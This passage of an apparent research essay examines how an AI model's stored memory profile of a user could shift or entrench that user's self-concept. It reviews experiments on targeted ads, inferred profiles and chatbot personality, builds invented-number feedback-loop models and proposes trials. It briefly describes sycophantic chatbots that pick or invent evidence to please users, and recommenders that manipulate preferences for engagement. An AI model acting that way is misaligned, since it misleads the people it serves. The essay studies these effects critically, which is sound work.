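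An assistant differs most from these experiments in how often it can repeat a label. Miller and colleagues' pupils heard theirs repeatedly, and the effect on them is one of the few that anyone followed for weeks. Most of the other participants heard a label once. An assistant with memory could bring up the same trait in conversations about work, exercise and holidays, as the tests of over-personalization suggest. Each mention might seem like a new observation, even if they all came from the same stored sentence.

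### Why a label that fits may do more

Swann's theory gives a reason to expect entrenchment more than shift. A simple model makes this clearer. Let $x$ be Maya's rating of herself and $c$ how certain she is of it, measured by the amount of evidence it seems to her to summarize. A label that puts her at $l$, and to which she gives weight $w$, changes her rating to

$$x' = \frac{cx + wl}{c + w}$$

and raises her certainty to $c + w$. The numbers that follow are invented, on the seven-point scale for finishing tasks.

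Suppose first that Maya rates herself at 5 with a certainty of 5, and that the label puts her at 3. If she gave the label a weight of 5, her rating would fall to 4. According to self-verification theory, she will discount the label because it doesn't fit her view of herself. If she therefore gives it a weight of only 1, her rating will fall to about 4.7.

Now suppose that she already rates herself at 3. The same label fits, so she gives it the full weight of 5. Her rating stays at 3, but her certainty doubles from 5 to 10. Over the following year she finishes several projects, which is evidence with a weight of 5 that she belongs at 6. Without the label she would have ended the year at 4.5:

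$$\frac{5 \times 3 + 5 \times 6}{10} = 4.5.$$

With the label she ends it at 4:

$$\frac{10 \times 3 + 5 \times 6}{15} = 4.$$

The entrenchment is −0.5, larger than the shift, even though nothing seemed to happen on the day she read the label. This result depends on how strongly she discounts a label that doesn't fit. If she had given both labels full weight, the shift would have been larger.

In the second case, Maya also counts her own view twice. The line in her profile came from her own remarks, so it contains no new evidence, but she mistakenly treats it as an independent opinion.

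Swann's research on relationships suggests another way an assistant could entrench people's views of themselves. In a 1985 experiment, he and Predmore gave people false test results that contradicted their self-views, then left them for five minutes with either a stranger or their romantic partner. The results changed people's self-views less if they had been with a partner who saw them as they saw themselves than if they had been with a stranger. This was equally true of people with low self-esteem who received flattering results. An assistant with an accurate profile could have the same effect as such a partner. If Maya mentions that her manager has praised her persistence, the assistant might reply that this is impressive given her history of not finishing things.

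The controls that let users edit their profiles could add to this. In another of Swann's studies, college students were more likely to plan to change roommates if their roommate's view of them differed from their own, even if the roommate's view was more favorable. Editing a profile is much easier than changing roommates. If users delete the lines that seem wrong and keep the ones that seem right, the profile will come to match how they saw themselves when they edited it, and could then keep that self-concept from changing.

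Swann does think that self-concepts can change permanently, but usually only when other people start treating the person differently. When a teenager becomes an adult or a student becomes a teacher, others adjust how they treat that person, which supports a new self-concept. An assistant with an outdated profile would not adjust. Maya's friends and colleagues may still notice that she has changed. But if she discusses her plans mostly with the assistant, its profile of her could influence her more than their views do.

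None of these experiments tested for entrenchment directly. Researchers could adapt them to do so by giving people a label that matches what they already believe about themselves, arranging for them to succeed repeatedly at something that contradicts the label, and measuring whether their self-ratings rise more slowly than those of people who received no label.

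## Experiments with targeted ads, inferred profiles and chatbots

Most of the labels in those experiments came from people, such as a teacher, a canvasser or a partner in a game, whereas an assistant's label comes from software. Maya might dismiss the label because she thinks a program can't know her, or trust it because it draws on so much of what she writes. Researchers have tested how people respond to software that seems to have drawn conclusions about them, first with online ads and more recently with profiles of office workers and with chatbots. None of these experiments used a commercial assistant's memory, so the results apply to it only indirectly.

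### What an ad implies about the person who sees it

Advertisers choose many online ads by tracking what each person searches for, reads and buys. If Maya learns that she saw an ad for hiking boots because of her browsing, she can infer that a company has classed her as outdoorsy, even though the ad doesn't describe her. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, call this an *implied social label*. They ran four studies to see whether people adjust their view of themselves to match such labels.

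In one, 188 college students spent ten minutes online, much of it on sites they chose, and then saw an ad for an invented restaurant called Eatery 21, which promised "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". Everyone saw the same ad. The researchers told some students that it reflected their browsing and others that it reflected their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) reports that students who heard the browsing explanation were the most likely to say the ad implied they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also the most interested in a discount coupon for the restaurant. Their average was 4.18 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.39 for the age-and-gender explanation and 3.56 for no explanation, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting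 Affect How We Think About Ourselves?*

This comparison looked at what the ad implied and whether students would buy, so it doesn't show that demographic targeting leaves people's self-concepts unchanged. The other three studies asked people about themselves. In one, 197 people saw an ad for an expensive watch. Those who believed the ad had targeted them individually rated their own sophistication at 5.15 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.36 for those who didn't. A group that the researchers had prompted to think about sophistication beforehand averaged only 4.54, so merely having it in mind doesn't explain the gap. An ad for an environmentally friendly speaker had a smaller effect. People who thought it had targeted them averaged 4.71 on a questionnaire about how green they were, compared with 4.44 for the others. The researchers write in The Conversation that those who thought the speaker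 ad had targeted them also became more interested in donating to an environmental charity.

The last study tested whether the label has to fit the person. The researchers asked 269 adults how interested they were in outdoor pursuits, then showed them an ad that associated a brand of hot chocolate with either the outdoors or the indoors. People with no interest in the outdoors didn't come to see themselves as outdoorsy, even if they thought the ad was targeted at them. Summers and colleagues conclude that an implied label changes how people see themselves only if they can plausibly connect it to something they have done.

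The label doesn't have to be true. None of the ads were actually based on anyone's browsing, so the explanation only had to seem believable. Maya would easily believe that she "struggles to finish what she starts", since she remembers dropping two courses.

One result from the hot chocolate study suggests that labels can also exaggerate traits people already have. Among people with little interest in the outdoors, those who thought an "accurate" ad had targeted them rated their outdoorsiness at 2.23, compared with 3.71 for those who saw the same ad without that belief. Mobile Marketing Magazine doesn't specify which ad this was, but the accurate one for these people was presumably the indoor version. If so, a label that already fitted them moved their self-ratings by about a point and a half, more than the watch or the speaker did. Similarly, a profile that correctly describes someone as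 a little disorganized could lead them to think of themselves as very disorganized.

Participants gave all of these ratings soon after the researchers told them that an ad had been targeted at them, and some may have guessed what answer the researchers expected. The studies are good evidence that people read meaning into software's choices, but weaker evidence that they still saw themselves differently the next day.

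### Whether it matters that the user knows

Summers and colleagues found these effects only when people knew that an ad reflected their behavior. Many targeted ads carry a small blue triangle, the AdChoices icon, which the advertising industry promoted in response to privacy concerns. The researchers suggest the icon may be largely responsible for the effect outside the laboratory, because it tells people the ad was targeted to them. However, Ohio State University notes that few people know what the icon means.

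A notice under an assistant's answer could do the same thing. If Maya asks about a nine-month certificate and the assistant suggests a two-week taster, she may think nothing of it. If the assistant adds a notice that it used its memories of her, she can guess what it has concluded about her, which is close to being told.

This seems to contradict the result of Snyder and Swann's competitive game, which suggested that acting on a label would affect Maya more if she *didn't* know about it. Both could be true, on different timescales. If Maya knows about the label, she can treat the suggestion as information about herself as soon as she reads it. Otherwise, her self-concept may stay the same for months, until she looks back over a year of short courses and decides that long ones aren't for her. The ad studies measured self-ratings straight after the ad, so they could detect only the immediate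 effect.

### Random career advice and an insulting fitness ad

The students who saw the restaurant ad could connect it with ten minutes of recent browsing. A memory profile may draw on years of chats, and its user often won't know which chat produced a particular line. *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, Petro's (2020) master's thesis at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes an experiment by French (2018) that is closer to this situation. Women gave French access to their Facebook data and received career recommendations supposedly based on all of it. The recommendations were random, but they still influenced how the women saw themselves.

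French found more change among women who thought the recommendation reflected something about them than among those who attributed it to the system or to chance. This is plausible, but the women chose their own explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the difference. A woman who already half believed she would make a good engineer would be more likely both to trust the recommendation and to describe herself in line with it.

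These studies all used neutral or flattering labels, and Petro tested whether an unflattering one would also work. Students sent in their Instagram data, which Petro deleted immediately, and the next day most of them saw three ads. The test ad was for ClassPass, a fitness app. Its caption either encouraged people to keep up their workouts during the pandemic or told them that being at home was "no excuse to be lazy" and that they should put down the chips. Petro told some students that an algorithm had matched the ads to their data, and others that the system had failed and the ads were random. A control group saw no ads. Everyone then rated their satisfaction with their appearance from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning greater satisfaction.

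| Caption | Told the ad was personalized | Told the ad was random |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting | 2.01 | 2.62 |
| Encouraging | 2.37 | 2.30 |

The control group averaged 2.35. The gap in the first row is large, about 0.85 standard deviations, and looks like clear evidence that an unflattering label from an algorithm can lower someone's self-concept.

The details make this result much less clear. None of the four groups differed significantly from the students who saw no ad. Nearly half of the 0.61-point gap arose because students who thought the insulting ad was random rated themselves higher than the control group did, perhaps because they were reacting against the ad. Students told that the insulting ad was personalized didn't find it any more personal than the others did, so the central manipulation seems to have failed. Despite random assignment, the group with the lowest appearance ratings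 also had lower general self-esteem than the other groups. Petro reports that the gap remained after adjusting for self-esteem, but in a sample of 120 people this imbalance is a good reason for caution.

Petro's other predictions also failed. Self-verification theory implies that people with low self-esteem should accept an insulting label more readily, but there was no sign of this. Contrary to French's result, the way students explained the ad didn't significantly change its effect. The feeling of being watched online didn't account for the effect either. But with around 24 people in each group, the study could have missed these patterns unless they were very strong. Only 145 of the 298 students who started the study handed over their data, and some of those who dropped out cited privacy, so the people most bothered by profiling may have been missing.

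### Giving the algorithm the benefit of the doubt

Petro also reviews earlier research suggesting that labels from software can change how people see themselves. In experiments by Walther and colleagues (2011) and by Carr and Hayes (2019), people presented themselves online as having a trait, such as extraversion, and then received feedback confirming it. Their self-concept moved toward that trait whether the feedback came from a person or a computer.

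In other studies, users looked at the interests that Google or Facebook had assigned to them for advertising. Eslami and colleagues (2018) found that many people who saw an incorrect interest looked for reasons it might be right. Hautea and colleagues (2020) found that people often assumed an odd inference reflected something they had done online, even if they couldn't remember doing it.

This could be a serious problem for memory profiles. If a friend says something unfair about Maya, she can ask what the friend is thinking of. But she knows that her profile draws on hundreds of conversations, most of which she has forgotten, so when she doesn't recognize a line in it, she may assume that the assistant noticed a pattern she had missed. Eslami and colleagues found that people who saw enough wrong inferences became disillusioned with the algorithm. A profile that is right about most things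 wouldn't disillusion her in this way, and its accurate lines about her job and her dog would make an inaccurate line about her character more believable.

### Twenty workers and their profiles

*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026) used a real profile, unlike the ad experiments, which falsely led people to believe that the software knew something about them. The researchers were working on AI agents that could write messages or attend meetings in a particular person's style, so they needed a description of how that person communicates.

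The ASPECT software gave OpenAI's o1 model a standard questionnaire on communication style, along with a worker's meeting transcripts and group chats. For each characteristic in the questionnaire, such as talkativeness, the model searched the transcripts and chats for examples. It then scored the worker from 1 to 5 on each item and gave a short reason. The 20 workers, all from one organization, had rated themselves on the same 92 items. Afterward they saw the two sets of scores side by side, with the model's reasons and the excerpts behind them.

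The model's scores agreed moderately with the workers' own, and it consistently overrated people on socially desirable traits. Workers used the excerpts to spot where the model had misjudged them, but they also revised some of their self-ratings after seeing its evidence. So a profile drawn from someone's real conversations can change their self-concept, at least as they report it at the time.

That isn't necessarily bad. People often see themselves differently from how others see them, and a worker who believes she never interrupts can learn from a transcript that shows her interrupting four times. But it is hard to distinguish correction, where the evidence leads someone to a more accurate view, from influence, where they change their view because the software gave them a different number.

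One test is whether the revised rating is closer to the truth, and colleagues' ratings could serve as a rough measure of that. Suppose the worker rates herself 3 for listening to other people's ideas, her colleagues would rate her 2.5, and the model, which is biased toward flattery, rates her 4. If she settles on 3.5, she has moved away from her colleagues' view. Splitting the difference improves a rating only if the truth lies more than a quarter of the way from her own rating to the model's. Because of the model's bias, such compromises would on average leave people with a slightly inflated opinion of themselves.

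The excerpts are also biased, because ASPECT instructed the model to find two to five instances *demonstrating* each characteristic in each batch of files. Almost anyone who attends enough meetings will have interrupted somebody two to five times. The excerpts can show that a worker sometimes interrupts, but they leave out the meetings in which she didn't, so they can't show whether she interrupts more than other people. When the model found no examples, the software scored the behavior as absent, so someone who talks a great deal over lunch but rarely in recorded meetings would be scored as quiet.

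An experiment could test whether workers change their self-ratings because of the evidence or because of the score they are shown. Researchers could show workers their real excerpts but randomly raise or lower the displayed score by one point, making the two versions two points apart. If workers shown the higher score then rated themselves 0.6 points above those shown the lower one, each extra displayed point would have raised self-ratings by 0.3 points, even though the evidence was the same. If the altered score made no difference, workers would be judging the evidence for themselves.

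### Ten minutes with GPT-4o

People's self-ratings can also change when nobody describes them. In *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations* (2024), Welker and colleagues found that two people rate their own personalities more alike after even one conversation. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, tested whether the same happens when one of the two is a chatbot.

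In one experiment, 92 American adults used a slider from 0 to 100% to rate themselves on 20 traits. Twelve were positive, such as cheerful, organized and loyal, and eight were negative, such as selfish, jealous and stingy. Each person then chatted by text with GPT-4o for five to 15 minutes. A random half chose from a list of personal topics, including their most treasured memory and what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half had impersonal topics, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. Afterward, everyone rated themselves again.

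To find out what GPT-4o was "like", the researchers had it fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged the answers. They measured how far each person was from the chatbot by adding up the differences across the 20 traits,

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{20} |s_i - a_i|,$$

where $s_i$ is the person's rating on a trait and $a_i$ is the chatbot's, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Topics | Distance before | Distance after | Change |
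|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 4.188 | 3.832 | −0.356 |
| Impersonal | 4.545 | 4.384 | −0.161 (not significant) |

People who discussed personal topics moved toward the chatbot in their ratings, significantly more than those who discussed impersonal ones. But 0.356 is a small change, less than two points per trait on a 100-point slider when spread over 20 traits. Across both groups, ratings changed by about eight points per trait in either direction, so most of the movement was unrelated to GPT-4o.

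Of the 46 people in the personal group, 33 (72%) said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the process is largely unconscious, but it might also mean that these people's views of themselves had changed very little.

People who had longer conversations tended to move further (correlation 0.245). They could stop whenever they liked after the first five minutes, so those who were getting on well with the chatbot may have both talked longer and moved further. People who moved further also enjoyed the conversation more. Li and colleagues suggest that designers could use this to make the experience more pleasant, by giving an AI traits that draw users toward it. They also warn that companies could abuse the effect to increase loyalty.

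### Did people move toward the chatbot, or just feel better?

GPT-4o rated itself between 65 and 87 out of 100 on every positive trait and between 9 and 17 on every negative one. Anyone who simply came to think better of themselves would therefore have moved closer to GPT-4o's ratings. The personal topics might well have made people think better of themselves, since they included an accomplishment they were proud of and the things they were most grateful for.

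The averages for all 92 participants fit this explanation. Self-ratings fell on all eight negative traits, by almost four points on average. They rose on eight of the 12 positive traits, and by about one point on average across all 12. People seem mainly to have admitted to fewer faults the second time.

Only four traits can help separate the two explanations. Participants initially rated themselves as more generous, organized, affectionate and loyal than GPT-4o rated itself. These ratings should have fallen if participants were moving toward the chatbot, and risen if they were just feeling better. Affectionate and loyal fell, generous and organized rose, and none changed by more than two points, so these averages give no reason to prefer either explanation. Welker and colleagues' result is harder to explain by people feeling better, because two people who both feel better after talking won't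 necessarily become more alike. A good test for chatbots would be to repeat the experiment with a chatbot that comes across as shy or disorganized.

The experiment also had no group that filled in the questionnaire twice without a conversation. Li and colleagues argue that the impersonal group makes up for this, because any effect of repeating the questionnaire should have appeared there too. But the impersonal group moved almost half as far as the personal group, and the study was too small to tell whether that movement was real. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the comparison between the two groups does show that discussing personal topics moved people about one point per trait further than discussing cats or Mars. To show that the chatbot caused the difference, the researchers would have needed a third group who wrote about the same personal topics in a diary.

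The claim that talking to the same chatbot makes people more alike is weaker still. Li and colleagues compared all 1,035 possible pairs among the 46 people in the personal group and found that the average distance within a pair fell from 5.319 to 5.065. Their test gave a $t$ statistic of about 10, which would be overwhelming evidence if the pairs were independent, but each person appears in 45 pairs, so one person with an unusual second set of ratings affects all 45. If the variation came entirely from differences between people rather than between particular pairings, the correct $t$ would be about 1.5, which could easily be chance. The true value is somewhere between 1.5 and 10.

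Finally, participants gave the second set of ratings straight after the chat. Li and colleagues describe the change as a short-term shift in how people felt, and leave open whether it would last or build up with repeated use.

### A chatbot's personality and a user's profile

Even if the effect is real, it differs from the effect of memory. GPT-4o had no stored information about these people, and only 13 of the 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of the traits on the questionnaire. People moved toward the chatbot's own traits, not toward a description of themselves. If Maya talked to it for long enough, her view of how organized she is would move toward GPT-4o's fairly high rating of itself, whatever her profile contained.

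If assistants adapted their personality to each user, a chatbot's personality could become partly a copy of the user's profile. Li and colleagues recommend something like this for AI companions, which could infer a user's traits and then express the positive ones themselves. A user whose self-image moved toward the chatbot's personality would then also move toward the profile. If the profile was accurate when it was created, the user would be drawn back toward who they were then. This would entrench their earlier self-image even if nobody told them what they were like or gave them different advice. The idea is speculative, but researchers could test it by giving a chatbot a personality based on each participant's self-ratings from a year earlier.

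### A trial of memory itself

A proper test of memory would assign it at random and follow people for months. Similar trials are feasible. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a longitudinal randomized study of chatbot use, from which Li and colleagues took their topics. Switching memory on for half the participants wouldn't be enough, because memory does several things at once. For example, users may confide more in an assistant that remembers them, and that could change how they see themselves even if the assistant never stored a trait label. A trial with four groups would separate these effects.

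| Group | What the assistant stores and uses | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | Nothing |
| Facts only | Jobs, plans and events, but no trait labels | The stored facts |
| Hidden labels | Facts and trait labels | The stored facts |
| Visible labels | Facts and trait labels | Everything |

Comparing the "facts only" and "hidden labels" groups would measure the effect of the assistant acting on trait labels, and comparing "hidden labels" with "visible labels" would measure what stating them adds. The software would generate labels for everyone to allow comparison, but would withhold them from the assistant in the first two groups. All four groups would use the same model, so any drift toward the model's own personality should affect them equally.

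The labels should also vary in accuracy, but it would be unethical to tell people for six months that they are lazy when they aren't. A gentler method would be to freeze a random half of the profiles after the first month and keep updating the rest. The frozen profiles would become less accurate as people changed, as happens in real products when a profile isn't updated. Researchers could check each label's accuracy against friends' ratings from the start and end of the trial. When the trial ends, everyone in the "hidden labels" group should be able to read their profile, with an explanation of how the software produced it.

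Participants would rate themselves every month on the traits in their own labels, and on several traits that no label mentioned. They would also report how certain they were of each rating. For shift, researchers would compare how far people moved toward their labels in each group. That method can't detect entrenchment, because someone whose label already matches their self-rating has nowhere to move. Instead, researchers could check whether people's self-ratings keep up with real changes. Let $\Delta f$ be the change in how a person's friends rate them on a trait, and $\Delta x$ the change in how they rate themselves. Within each group, researchers would estimate

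$$\Delta x = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta f.$$

A smaller $\beta$ in the groups with labels would be evidence of entrenchment. Suppose $\alpha$ is zero, and $\beta$ is 0.6 without labels and 0.3 with them. If Maya became much more persistent and her friends' ratings rose by two points, she would raise her own rating by 1.2 points without the label but by only 0.6 with it. Because friends' ratings are imprecise, $\beta$ would look smaller than it is, but the effect should be similar in every group.

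The trial would have to be large. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations calls for about 1,600 people per group if researchers compare only the final ratings. Adjusting for people's initial ratings would help a good deal. If initial and final ratings correlate at 0.7, the number falls to

$$1600 \times (1 - 0.7^2) \approx 820,$$

or about 3,300 people in all. OpenAI or Google could recruit that many very easily, while university researchers would probably have to build their own assistant, as Jain and colleagues did for their 38 students.

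Detecting entrenchment would take more participants, because most adults don't change much in six months and those who stay the same provide no evidence about it. Researchers could improve their chances by recruiting people about to start college, a first job or a new career, since they are more likely to change and have plenty of reasons to ask an assistant what they are capable of.

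## Mathematical models of the loop between a profile and a person

Most of the experiments so far gave people a label once and measured its effect soon afterward. An assistant with memory can apply the same label for months, while what its user says and does feeds into the next version of the profile. This is the fourth link in the chain, and its results are hard to predict by intuition, because a small effect repeated every week could fade, settle at a fixed size or keep growing.

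The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers the general theory of predictions that change what they predict. The models closest to Maya's case are of recommender systems, but few let both the recommender and the user change, according to *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025).

### Loops that run away and loops that settle

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked when a recommender drives someone's interests to extremes. They represent interest in an item as a number $\mu_t$ that changes each time the person sees the item, and call it *degenerate* if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started. In their simplest version,

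$$\mu_{t+1} = (1 + k)\mu_t + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant drift and $k$ is how strongly interest feeds on itself. If $k$ is positive, interest grows exponentially (unless it starts exactly at the balance point). If $k$ is between −2 and 0, interest settles at $-b/k$. With $b = 0$ and a starting interest of 1, fifty steps at $k = 0.1$ take it to about 117, and fifty steps at $k = -0.1$ take it to 0.005.

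So whether interests become extreme depends almost entirely on the sign of $k$. The more general theorem, which allows for chance, makes a similar assumption that strong interest tends to get stronger and strong dislike tends to deepen. The recommender mainly affects the speed. In simulations with 100 items, recommenders with perfect information about the user's interests drove those interests to extremes fastest, followed by recommenders that learned from clicks, and then by ones that picked items at random.

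In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues drew the effect of a click at random from a range centered on zero. For about half the items, then, a click lowers interest, and interest in those items drifts back toward the middle. Their statement that interest in every simulated item goes to infinity therefore can't be right.

For Maya, a positive $k$ would mean that the worse she thinks of herself, the faster her opinion falls. This may happen to some people, but most have something to pull them back, such as friends or the courses they do finish. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, include an anchor of this kind. Their model has one reader and one news site. The reader's opinion runs from −1 to 1, and after each headline it becomes a weighted average of their original opinion $o_0$ (weight $\alpha$), their current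 opinion (weight $\beta$) and the headline's position, which is either −1 or 1 (weight $\gamma$). The site usually shows whichever side has got the higher rate of clicks, and shows the other side with probability $\varepsilon$. If one side stays ahead, the reader's average opinion settles at

$$\frac{\alpha o_0 \pm \gamma(1 - 2\varepsilon)}{\alpha + \gamma}.$$

In one of their examples, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.15, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the reader's opinion starts at 0.3. It ends up around 0.6 or around −0.3, depending on which side gets ahead, whereas random headlines would lead to 0.15. The anchor limits how far the opinion moves but doesn't return it to its starting point, because the headlines never stop. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), people can drift back to their baseline by consuming less of what the system recommends.

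### Changing what people do, or what they want

A loop can also change people's behavior while their preferences stay the same. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. Users choose from a ranked list by weighing each item's appeal against its position. An item in tenth place has to appeal to a user about six times as much as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

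The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their choices overlapped. When they trained the recommender only once, the pairs' choices briefly overlapped slightly more than they would have with ideal recommendations. When they retrained it at every step on choices it had already influenced, the extra overlap kept growing, with no matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. Users who lost the most satisfaction tended to be those whose choices had converged most.

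This result follows from assuming that people favor what is near the top and that the system treats their choices as evidence of what they want. An assistant would make the same mistake if it suggested the two-week taster to Maya and then treated her choice of it as evidence that she avoids long courses.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) assumed the opposite in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, that preferences do change. Their simulated users gradually adopt "convenient" preferences, which they expect the recommender to satisfy. The researchers compared three recommenders: a short-sighted one, one that maximized long-term engagement, and one that did the same but was penalized for changing users. They scored the content users chose by three sets of preferences: the users' final ones, their initial ones, and the "natural" ones they would have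 developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Score by resulting preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender does best if judged only by whether people like what they get, but worst if judged by the preferences they started with or would otherwise have developed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built the simulation so that a recommender would gain from manipulating people, by making certain preferences easier to serve. The simulation shows what could happen if people adapt in this way, but doesn't show that they do.

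The "natural" preferences serve as the comparison needed to detect entrenchment, as Maya's December without the label does. Scoring by initial preferences is riskier, because an assistant trained only to keep its users' preferences unchanged would be trained to entrench them. The researchers warn that they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static.

### A small model of Maya and her profile

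None of these models includes a stored description of the person. The following model does, but it is only an illustration, and all of its numbers are invented.

Let $s$ be Maya's rating of how well she finishes things, from 0 to 100, $m$ the rating implied by her profile, and $b$ her actual conduct on the same scale. At each step,

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + a(m_t - s_t) + c(b - s_t),$$

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + u(s_t - m_t).$$

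Here $a$ is how strongly the profile pulls her self-rating toward it, whether she reads the label or the assistant acts on it. The parameter $c$ is how strongly her own conduct pulls her self-rating, and $u$ is how quickly the profile updates to match her current self-rating.

Suppose that after a bad year Maya's self-image and her profile are both at 30, but she has changed and her conduct is now at 70. Let $a$ and $c$ both be 0.1. Without memory, $a$ would be zero and she would close a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, so the gap would halve every 6.6 steps.

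If the assistant has a profile but never updates it ($u = 0$), her self-rating stops where the two influences balance:

$$s = \frac{am + cb}{a + c} = \frac{3 + 7}{0.2} = 50.$$

She judges herself 20 points too harshly for as long as she uses the assistant. The formula has the same form as the one for the news reader, except that her conduct is the anchor and the old label replaces the headlines.

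If the profile updates slowly ($u = 0.05$), she does reach 70, but it takes far longer. Write $x$ for the gap between her conduct and her self-rating, and $y$ for the gap between her conduct and the profile. Then

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8x_t + 0.1y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.05x_t + 0.95y_t.$$

In the long run, each step multiplies both gaps by about 0.978, the larger eigenvalue of this system, so they halve only about every 31 steps. The profile can't improve until Maya thinks better of herself, and meanwhile it slows that change.

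| Step | No memory | Profile updates slowly | Profile never updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 56 | 49 | 48 |
| 20 | 65 | 54 | 50 |
| 50 | 70 | 62 | 50 |
| 100 | 70 | 67 | 50 |

At step 10 the last two columns are almost the same. If a step is a week, a ten-week study could detect that memory was holding people back, but it would be unlikely to distinguish a delay from a permanent bias.

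The length of the delay depends mostly on how $a$ compares with $u$. Adding up the gap between Maya's conduct and her self-rating over all steps gives

$$\frac{b - s_0}{c}\left(1 + \frac{a}{u}\right),$$

which is 1,200 here, compared with 400 without memory. With $u = 0.5$ the total would be only 480, and the gap would halve about every 8 steps. With $u = 0.01$ it would halve about every 140 steps, or nearly three years if a step is a week. Someone who went through that would hardly care that the bias was technically temporary.

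The model also assumes that the profile follows what Maya believes about herself rather than what she does. This seems reasonable for an assistant that knows her only through her messages. If the profile followed her behavior at the same slow rate of 0.05, the gap would halve about every 14 steps instead of every 31.

### Without an anchor in conduct

If $c$ is zero, Maya's conduct no longer corrects her self-rating. This could happen because she never compares the rating with what she does, or because her conduct follows it so closely that she never sees a difference. For example, she might not start any long courses because she thinks she can't finish them.

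In this case the quantity $us + am$ never changes, because whatever the self-rating gains, the profile loses in proportion. Both settle at

$$\frac{u s_0 + a m_0}{u + a}.$$

If Maya's self-concept starts at 50 and her first profile puts her at 30, both end at about 37 with $u = 0.05$. Raising $u$ to 0.5 brings the result up to about 47. The first label has a permanent effect even though the assistant keeps updating the profile, because the updates are based on a self-concept that the assistant has already changed.

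*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in a model of belief. A perfectly rational user who starts undecided states an opinion, and a chatbot responds with evidence. If the chatbot always picks or invents whatever evidence best supports the user's opinion, half of the simulated users become at least 99% confident of something false. Which users do so depends on the opinion they happened to state first. If the chatbot sometimes answers impartially, those answers pull users toward the truth, and fewer go wrong. Restricting the chatbot to true statements also helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can still choose which truths to mention.

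These users go wrong because they don't know that the chatbot is choosing its evidence to please them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the same error, in which someone treats an echo of their own belief as independent evidence. This error is a good reason to think that $a$ could be above zero even for sensible people. Chandra and colleagues found that warning users made these spirals rarer but didn't eliminate them.

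Maya's case probably lies between the extremes, where her conduct only partly follows her self-concept. Suppose she starts at 30 with conduct at 70, as before, but her conduct also moves 5% of the way toward her self-rating at each step. Without memory, the two would meet at about 57. With a profile that starts at 30 and has $u = 0.05$, her self-rating, her conduct and the profile all settle at 46. The profile permanently leaves her with a lower opinion of herself than she would have had without it, and she also finishes less.

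In this model, memory does lasting harm only if the assistant doesn't keep the profile up to date, the person's behavior follows their self-concept, or their behavior never corrects their self-concept. Otherwise, memory only delays change.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides some experimental evidence of loops between people and AI. In experiments with 1,401 people, interacting with AI amplified people's biases more than interacting with other people did. The experiments did not test how participants judged their own character.

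*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) comes closer to testing whether people start to behave as predicted. In one of its studies, 201 people played five rounds of a game with two boxes. Box A always held a dollar. Box B held three dollars if an AI had supposedly predicted that the player would take only Box B, and was empty if it had predicted that they would take both. The predictions never changed, yet their accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which Naito and Shirado call a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the significant change came from the group for whom the AI always predicted "both". Box B was always empty for them, so they may simply have learned that taking it alone paid nothing, which makes this weak evidence that people come to act as an AI predicts.

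### What researchers would have to measure

Nobody has measured $a$, $c$ or $u$ for an assistant and its users, or how closely people's behavior follows their self-concept. Of these, $u$ is the easiest to estimate, because researchers can send an assistant messages from an invented person who changes and measure how long the profile takes to reflect the change.

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier one is out of date. For example, someone who cycles to work later mentions having broken a leg. The best existing model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. It was right 92% of the time when the two remarks concerned the same fact and the researchers asked directly whether the old one still held, but only 30% of the time when the question took the old fact for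 granted. The lower score matters for Maya because she may well ask a question of that kind, such as "Since I never finish anything, which short course should I take?"

They also looked inside a memory system called LightMem. When new evidence arrived, the system recalled the outdated entry 60.5% of the time, but it marked for update only 3.3% of the entries it recalled. Multiplying these gives about a 2% chance that a contradicting remark gets the old entry marked for update. If Maya made one such remark per step, $u$ would be about 0.02 and the gap in the earlier example would halve only every 73 steps. This estimate is very rough because LightMem was running on GPT-4o Mini, an older model, and the entries were mostly everyday facts, not trait labels.

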